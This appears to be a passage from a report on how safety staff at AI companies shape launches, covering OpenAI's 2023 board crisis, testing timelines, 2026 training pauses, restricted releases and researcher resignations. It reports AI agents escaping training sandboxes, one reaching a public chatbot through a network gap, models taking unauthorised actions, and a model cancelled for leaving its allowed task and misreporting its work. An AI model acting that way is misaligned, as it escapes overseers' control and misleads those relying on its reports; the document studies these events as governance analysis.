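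Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported it much more than he did, and that talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner responded that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

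Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and a board that would rather see its company collapse than reverse itself is hard to threaten. But if staff had left en masse for Microsoft, the research that worried the directors would probably have continued, with many of the same people now beyond the reach of OpenAI's nonprofit board. This may help explain why the directors gave way.

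Sutskever signed the employees' letter on the Monday. He later testified that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) also notes that he publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. His reversal did not by itself undo the dismissal, because Altman and Brockman were off the board and the three independent directors still had a majority of the remaining four. They had the legal authority to keep Altman out, but too few employees were willing to work for his replacement.

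Later that week the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Lessin's *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?* describes the terms as a new board, which Altman would not join at first, and an independent review of the old board's allegations. Toner and McCauley resigned. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him.

In the worked example, a board backed down when an override would hurt it more than a retreat. OpenAI's directors learned the full harm of an override only after they had carried it out, when a retreat had become far more damaging for them too. Smaller steps might have been easier to sustain. The board could have ordered Altman to disclose every test that had skipped the joint safety committee, or required the committee to report to a director. Sutskever feared that any such step would warn Altman and end the inquiry. The directors had to choose between a modest measure that might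 fail quietly and a drastic one that they hadn't prepared the company to accept.

### Did safety concerns prompt the removal?

A special committee led by Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. It stated that Altman's removal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). The summary also ruled out the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors as causes. It attributed the removal to a loss of trust, without describing its cause. The directors unanimously endorsed Altman and Brockman as leaders, and Altman rejoined the board.

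WilmerHale criticized the old directors for rushing, giving key stakeholders no notice, and dismissing Altman without holding a full inquiry or letting him respond to their concerns, according to the findings quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss him. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

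The former directors' testimony conflicts with this less than it first appears to. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". McCauley worried that the board couldn't properly oversee the company when, she believed, the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. None of this suggests that the directors removed Altman because they thought a particular model was about to hurt someone.

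Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India fits both descriptions. A lawyer asking whether the model endangered anyone there might conclude that product safety played no part in the removal. A director would notice that Microsoft had bypassed a safety committee and that the chief executive hadn't reported it. The failure to report may be the more serious problem for safety staff, because a board can still stop a dangerous model it hears about, but it can't tell which launches to stop if it doesn't trust what it hears.

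Neither side's evidence settles how misleading Altman was. The old directors relied partly on second-hand claims, and Sutskever has since said he learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The outside investigators could interview more people, but the public has only OpenAI's summary of what they found. Taylor and Summers, the new directors who commissioned the investigation, joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, though the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and felt too removed from the investigation to judge it.

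Taylor and Summers also said that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". That is useful evidence of how he treated the new board, but much weaker evidence of how he treated the old one, since any chief executive would probably take more care to inform directors after losing his job over the issue.

The crisis may also have made the board a less promising place to take a safety concern. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI at OpenAI, testified that she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Employees had also seen how quickly a board could lose a fight with a popular chief executive, and how vulnerable its members were. In October 2023, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported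 the idea. A chief executive who sits on the board can try to remove the director employees might otherwise turn to.

After the crisis, in December 2023, OpenAI clarified that its board could hold back a model that the company's leaders considered safe (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023)). The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI (2024) announced the following May initially included Altman. But the directors of 2023 already had enough authority to dismiss the chief executive. They lacked reliable information and support inside the company, which a power to delay launches doesn't automatically provide.

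### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

There appears to be no similarly detailed account of a safety concern reaching the board at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The nearest well-documented case at Google is the Bard evaluation, which went to executives. The published accounts don't mention any appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Google DeepMind's staff also have to bypass two chief executives to reach the board, their own and Google's, whereas OpenAI's staff have to bypass only one. A researcher who knew one of the Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council might be able to raise an urgent concern informally.

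Anthropic has written down more of the process for taking concerns to the board. Its noncompliance reports can reach directors even when they concern the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the official under suspicion isn't the only person who hears the complaint. This addresses the weakness OpenAI had in 2023. However, a complaint that the chief executive was giving directors misleading information might not count as a report of noncompliance.

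There is no public example of Anthropic's directors overruling executives after such a report, or declining to. More is known about OpenAI, mostly because Musk's lawsuit revealed private texts, a confidential memo and sworn testimony from former directors. Without the lawsuit, the public would have little more than the board's original statement, the former directors' interviews and the summary of the outside review. The lack of similar evidence about Anthropic and Google DeepMind is equally consistent with directors settling disputes privately and with concerns never reaching them.

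## Can safety staff slow a launch they cannot stop?

OpenAI's directors lost their fight with Sam Altman partly because firing him was such a drastic step. Asking for a delay is much milder and often doesn't look like a dispute. A tester who says an evaluation needs another week is doing ordinary work, and an executive can agree without admitting that the product might be dangerous. But the executive can also refuse, so the tester's power depends on how much trouble a refusal would cause.

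### How staff gain time without a veto

Testing takes time even when nobody is trying to slow a launch. Automated tests may finish overnight, but experts who try to misuse a model need days or weeks, and staff then have to work out what the results mean. Suppose testers have a 10 percent chance each week of finding a particular flaw. The chance that they have found it rises to about 57 percent after eight weeks (1 − 0.9⁸) and about 94 percent after 26. Each week adds less than the one before, so the first few weeks are the most worth defending.

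In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* says this was the second delay in four weeks and that Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI can't take back weights once people have copied them, so it couldn't rely on fixing problems after the launch, the way it had with GPT-4o that spring. It released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. According to the model card, OpenAI had trained a version to be good at dangerous biology and hacking, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. The public record doesn't show whether the SAG had asked for the extra weeks or Altman had offered them.

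A result that crosses a threshold can delay a launch for longer, because the company must first build whatever the threshold requires, such as OpenAI's safeguards for a High model. While engineers build them, the testers don't have to keep persuading the company to wait.

An unfinished report delays a launch only if someone's approval depends on it. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could wait for the Safeguards Report before agreeing to a launch. OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group cannot delay a launch this way. Even so, a chief executive who launches before the report is ready may later have to explain that decision to the board, regulators or a court.

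For example, suppose that overruling the safety staff would cost the leadership $30 million in damaged trust and possible resignations, and that each week of delay would cost $10 million (these figures are again invented). If staff ask for two more weeks, waiting costs $20 million, so the leadership waits. If they ask for four, waiting costs $40 million, so the leadership overrules them immediately and they get no extra time. An open-ended request does even worse. If a competitor then launches a similar product and the weekly cost rises to $25 million, waiting even two weeks costs $50 million, and the leadership would overrule that request too.

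### How leaders take the time back

A company can limit delay by fixing the launch date before the tests begin. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing started. The newspaper also reported that safety staff felt pressure to rush through a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks, and quoted one person as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

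A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that staff had squeezed the tests into a week. The team member thought that was enough time but not the best way to work, and said the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests, worked very long hours and had no time to check their results. Its sources said a fuller analysis after the launch put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published report on the model rated this risk medium, a level at which the company's framework then allowed release. If the sources were right, the shortened tests missed something that a few more weeks would have revealed.

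The testing period can also shrink from one model to the next. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week before its planned release. GPT-4 went through about six months of tests before its 2023 launch, and one person who worked on the tests said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months.

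OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at the company, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could reasonably explain some of the reduction in testing time. A company that knows what to look for can run a thousand tests at once, and the six months of testing in 2023 probably included a lot of waiting. But in the invented example above, automated tests would need a 94 percent chance of finding the flaw in one week to match 26 weeks of the older method. They are least likely to do so for a capability nobody expected, because someone has to think of the danger before writing a test for it.

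The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Testing an earlier version gives staff more time before a fixed launch date, but a late change, such as the thumbs-up signal in the 2025 GPT-4o update, may go into the product after the main safety tests.

Leaders can also change the rule that would have required a delay. Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled back this promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on with weaker protections. The change made it harder for staff to obtain a delay, because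 a researcher who believes a model has outrun its safeguards can still ask for a pause but can no longer cite the company's promise.

### Google's caution over LaMDA

Google kept its most capable chatbots from the public for about three years. After it declined to release Meena in 2020, its researchers developed a successor, LaMDA, which the company showed at its developer conference in May 2021. Two of LaMDA's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to give the public access. According to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal account, executives repeatedly turned them down and at least once said that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

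In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try LaMDA through an app that restricted them to a few set activities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. At a staff meeting in December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, were still defending caution, according to CNBC. Dean said Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up did. About eight weeks later, Pichai announced Bard, which ran on a lighter version of LaMDA.

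Google was probably sincere about the safety standards that held LaMDA back, and it had spent some of the delay improving the model's filters. But it also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on search advertisements, and an embarrassing answer would have hurt Google more than a small competitor. As long as safety, reputation and advertising revenue were all reasons to wait, nobody could tell how much influence the safety reviewers had.

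ChatGPT made it expensive to wait, so these motives no longer all favored delay. Employees' comments on Bard show that they still thought the chatbot was unsafe, but Google launched it 16 weeks after ChatGPT. This suggests that the earlier delay depended heavily on the executives' own reasons for caution. If the review process had real power to delay a launch, it should have mattered more when those reasons weakened, but there is little sign that it did.

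### OpenAI's delays from July to November 2026

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the second half of 2026. These events overlapped, and readers can easily mistake a pause in training for a launch delay.

OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July and immediately stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to late July, although OpenAI announced it only on 18 August. The pause was a response to the break-in, and its date suggests that it began before OpenAI knew that its next model, Astra, might be dangerous enough to count as Critical.

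The finding about Astra came on the night of 6 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, said that after the latest evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026).

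By 18 August some of the Astra work had resumed, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments before other projects. The company said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place.

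On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were now good enough for a launch. In one test, Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

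OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra within the next ten days, four or five weeks after the finding, but the finding may have delayed the launch by less than that. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release but did not give the original date, and Axios reported on 7 August that the release timing had been unclear. The delay was about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, but if it had planned for early September, most of the new security work may have fitted into time it already had.

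The next pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tried to break the system again. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access.

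This second pause did not stop launches. Writing on 29 September, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. A company can release a finished model while training of its successor is on hold, so safety staff who win a pause in training may still have to argue separately to delay a launch.

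On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It did so only after The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the task it was allowed to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model had also become more persistent, which makes it more useful for long tasks but also more likely to push past a restriction.

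The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to let problems such as deception block a launch. Going by the public explanation, it also had nothing to do with the Preparedness Framework's list of catastrophic capabilities. Staff therefore seem to have gained some influence over ordinary model misbehaviour that they lacked 18 months earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on the intended date in October. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, and OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent to reduce these omissions. OpenAI evidently doesn't require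 a new model to match the old one on every measure of honesty. Outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was, or how large a decline OpenAI would accept.

| Delay | Trigger | Who decided | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI hasn't said | Two weeks from late July; until 28 August for the largest run | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
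| Slower development and release of Astra | Evaluations that could not rule out the Critical level | OpenAI hasn't said; its framework leaves the launch to the chief executive | Four or five weeks from the finding to the launch | OpenAI's judgement on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient |
| Second pause in training and evaluation | An agent's access to a public chatbot | OpenAI hasn't said | 20 September to 1 October | A fix and tighter limits on internet access |
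| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within scope and on honest reporting | OpenAI hasn't said; the head of safety systems explained the decision | Permanent for that model | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in mid-November |

### Claude Mythos and other restricted releases

A company can also launch a model to a few customers and make everyone else wait. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, its most capable model for finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

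Safety staff presumably supplied much of the evidence about what Mythos could do. Anthropic's policy also gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a part in launch decisions, so at least one safety official probably approved the restrictions. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic's commercial leaders wanted a wider launch and that safety staff talked them out of it. The person who defended the caution in June came from the product side. If both sides agreed from the start, the Mythos case shows that Anthropic will restrict a dangerous model, but not much about what its safety staff could achieve in a disagreement.

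Governments can impose the same kind of delay. Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Staff may have welcomed the request, but it came from outside the company.

Restricted releases appeal to safety staff partly because executives accept them more readily than a full delay. The company can still announce its model on time, and some customers can start paying for it. OpenAI took this approach with Astra's advanced hacking abilities, which it initially offered only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their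 own systems. A safety researcher who asks for more time on a model like this has to consider the attacks that defenders might have prevented with it.

### Did staff cause these delays?

To show that safety staff caused a delay, one would want to know what they recommended, when, and what leadership would have done otherwise. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to providing this evidence. OpenAI had clearly intended to launch the model in October, but the tests went badly and the launch did not happen. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

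That is good evidence that staff supplied the reason for the cancellation, but weaker evidence that they could have forced one. Nobody has reported whether Altman resisted, or whether Jain or the SAG formally recommended dropping the model. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that week, since an agent had escaped eight days earlier and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Training and evaluation were still paused, so OpenAI would probably have struggled to retrain and retest the model in time for October anyway.

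In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the cancellation but said outsiders need a way to determine how such decisions are made. Publishing a dated recommendation from the SAG, with the chief executive's reply, would resolve most of the uncertainty about GPT-6.1 without revealing anything about how the model works.

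The written procedure gives staff a stronger claim to have slowed Astra, because the SAG, an internal safety group, decides whether a model has reached a threshold. If OpenAI followed its own rules, the SAG made the finding that obliged everyone else to slow down. But OpenAI was already tightening its security after Hugging Face. In the week of the finding, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The Astra finding might have led to the same delay without those security concerns, but there is no way to know.

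The two pauses in training look more like responses to incidents. Safety staff may have proposed them, and under the August monitoring rules the teams on call could stop a suspicious run themselves. OpenAI's account of 20 September describes stopping one run first and pausing everything else later. The on-call teams may have taken the first step and executives the second. In either case, the escape had already given them a reason to pause. A researcher who had asked for a company-wide pause on 19 September, because the network restrictions might have a gap, would have found it much harder to get one.

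Anthropic also paused some training, though again only after an incident, in which its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job. Such criteria help protect a delay once it has begun, because an impatient executive has to argue that the team has met them instead of just announcing that it has waited long enough.

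Commercial motives are harder to rule out. By 11 September, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that is short of computing power loses less by postponing its next model, because it would struggle to serve the new customers the model attracted. The safety reasons may still be true, but a delay in September 2026 may have cost OpenAI less than it would have in a year with spare capacity and a competitor close behind.

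Staff may have had more influence by acting together than through any launch review. Siddiqui also reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting that September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Because some signatories had the power to order a slowdown themselves, it is unclear from the letter whether staff persuaded leaders or leaders persuaded staff.

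## What do public resignations and open letters achieve?

Safety staff who lose an argument inside the company can resign and publicly explain why, or keep their jobs and sign an open letter. Neither step gives them any authority over a launch, so the effect depends on how colleagues, politicians and the company's executives respond.

A resignation is persuasive partly because the person gives up a salary and often shares in the company. People rarely give up that much for something they don't believe, and economists call such an act a costly signal. In an invented example, 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers think it is taking grave risks. In a year, 10 percent of the worried researchers resign and give the risk as their reason. So do 1 percent of the others, perhaps to settle a score or promote a start-up. That makes 20 sincere resignations and eight insincere ones, so an outsider can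 be about 71 percent sure that any one of them is sincere. If a competitor offered everyone the same pay, and 5 percent of the others now resigned and gave the same reason, there would be 40 insincere resignations alongside the same 20 sincere ones, and the figure would fall to 33 percent.

The calculation doesn't show whether the person is right, because a researcher who gives up a fortune over a danger may still have misjudged the risk.

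The company also loses a skilled employee, who often stays in the industry by joining a competitor. Fortune (2024) listed safety researchers who left OpenAI in the months after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. In July 2026, Leike and two people on that list, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, signed an open letter as employees of Anthropic. A third person on the list, John Schulman, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier*.

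The main drawback of resigning is that the critic can no longer influence decisions from inside the company. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, could have done more by staying. That depends on how much influence the person had. A junior researcher on another team may have had no say in any launch, while the person who writes the safety report for each launch sees the evidence before the decision and can argue about how to describe it.

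### Five people who left

Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, according to Lawfare, and Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute." That part of his complaint was specific enough for someone with access to the company's records to check. Altman replied on X that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

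Two researchers left within days of each other in February 2026. One resigned from OpenAI over "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy, according to CNN (2026). The other, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team, wrote that the "world is in peril" and that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He also mentioned bioterrorism and other dangers, and his warning was so broad that it gave Anthropic little to respond to.

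Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, so he was not safety staff as this report uses the term. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

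Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how seriously he took the danger, but not that Anthropic had mishandled a launch.

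David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and fixing whatever went wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

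Robinson blamed the company's culture more than gaps in its rules. He said it "sprints from one launch to the next", which a company may do while following every rule it has.

OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the failures the departing staffer described, but they don't directly address his claim that the company moves too fast.

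| Who and when | Role | Stated complaint | Company's reply | What happened in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Products came before safety, and his team lacked computing power | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | OpenAI dissolved the team and formed the Safety and Security Committee; more safety researchers left |
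| A researcher, February 2026 | OpenAI researcher | The advertising strategy | OpenAI had already said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers | No publicly known change to the strategy |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team | Constant pressure to set aside what mattered most | No detailed public answer | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, then restricted access to Claude Mythos |
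| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | A reckless race to build AI that improves itself | Anthropic defended its safeguards; its chief executive mostly agreed with Coxon | Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, but not for a halt |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | A culture of trial and error, with too little care | OpenAI listed its security and monitoring improvements | By early December, OpenAI had added a review before staff use new models, and had launched GPT-6.2 Astra |

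### Did the companies do what the critics asked?

The last column shows the order of events, which doesn't establish that one caused another. In the same month that Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called a core safety commitment. Anthropic also restricted its most dangerous model in April, but anyone who credited Sharma with that restriction would have to explain why the company dropped its promise.

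Several measures that might look like a response to Robinson came before his essay. By the end of September, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, paused its most advanced training and proposed safety cases. His resignation can't have caused any of these, though he may have argued for them while he was still at OpenAI.

Leike wanted more computing power for safety research and more attention to preparing for the next models. OpenAI instead dissolved his team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reports that less than ten days later the company announced a new safety committee led by Altman. The committee gave the board a closer view of safety decisions, but it did not restore a group of researchers with their own computing budget.

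In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team as Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on the subject, resigned (Obsolete, *End of an Era*). A company may close a team because its leader has left, or the leader may leave because the closure is coming. Either way, the remaining staff lose a senior person who could have taken their concerns to the leadership.

Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. Five days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo. But the day before the interview, Amodei had written in an essay that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

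When a chief executive publicly accepts that the danger is real, employees can quote him in the next internal argument. The company also can't easily dismiss a tester's worries as fringe once its own leader has said, "We need to slow down," as Amodei did in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). But Amodei had signed a letter on the same theme in July, so Coxon may not have changed Amodei's mind. A chief executive can also agree with a departing critic about the problem without accepting the proposed remedy. In 2024, Altman agreed with Leike while dissolving the team Leike had led.

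### Why Coxon's warning spread so widely

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million in 2024 and Sharma's about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike had led a safety team and cited a specific broken promise. Coxon had been at the company for four months and made no specific complaint about a launch, but drew about 28 times as many views.

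paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". A stranger can dismiss one person who quits as disgruntled, but it is harder to dismiss people who agree with him and still work there.

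Coxon's resignation complicates Hirschman's point that a departure leaves fewer people to complain, because the people who stayed complained more loudly for at least a few days after he left. His colleagues presumably held these views already. Hubinger and Coxon had both signed the July letter, but it did not include anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Coxon's resignation made it easier for others to say in public what he said he had heard colleagues say in private.

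Lichtenberg says the public was ready to listen. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and other polls put opposition to a local data center at 71 percent or more. Such opposition barely existed when Leike resigned. Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether a warning is true. Timing and publicity also helped. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread, which suggests that Coxon had planned the announcement with reporters.

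Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already been drafting a bill, according to paddo. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

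Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had alarmed the public without telling people what to do. Coxon's sixth post did suggest a temporary ban, but that decision belongs to governments and companies, and most of his readers could do little about it. His colleagues could act more directly. He urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and if many had also resigned, they would have caused Anthropic a problem that public attention alone could not.

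Attention from a smaller, better informed audience may matter more for someone like Robinson. J. Nathan Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and wrote that people should take notice when Robinson decides a problem can't be solved from inside. People who know someone's record can judge how much it takes to make that person quit, which the public usually can't.

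### Open letters

Staff who sign a letter together keep their jobs, at least at first, and the company can't easily portray their concern as one person's grievance. They also have to agree on the wording, so a letter with a thousand signatures will usually ask only for something most of the company can accept.

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and six of them were anonymous, according to The Hill. The New York Post (2024) reported that 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, support a culture of open criticism,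 set up an anonymous channel to the public and regulators, and promise not to retaliate. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company did not release products until the necessary safeguards were in place, which did not address the complaint about confidentiality agreements.

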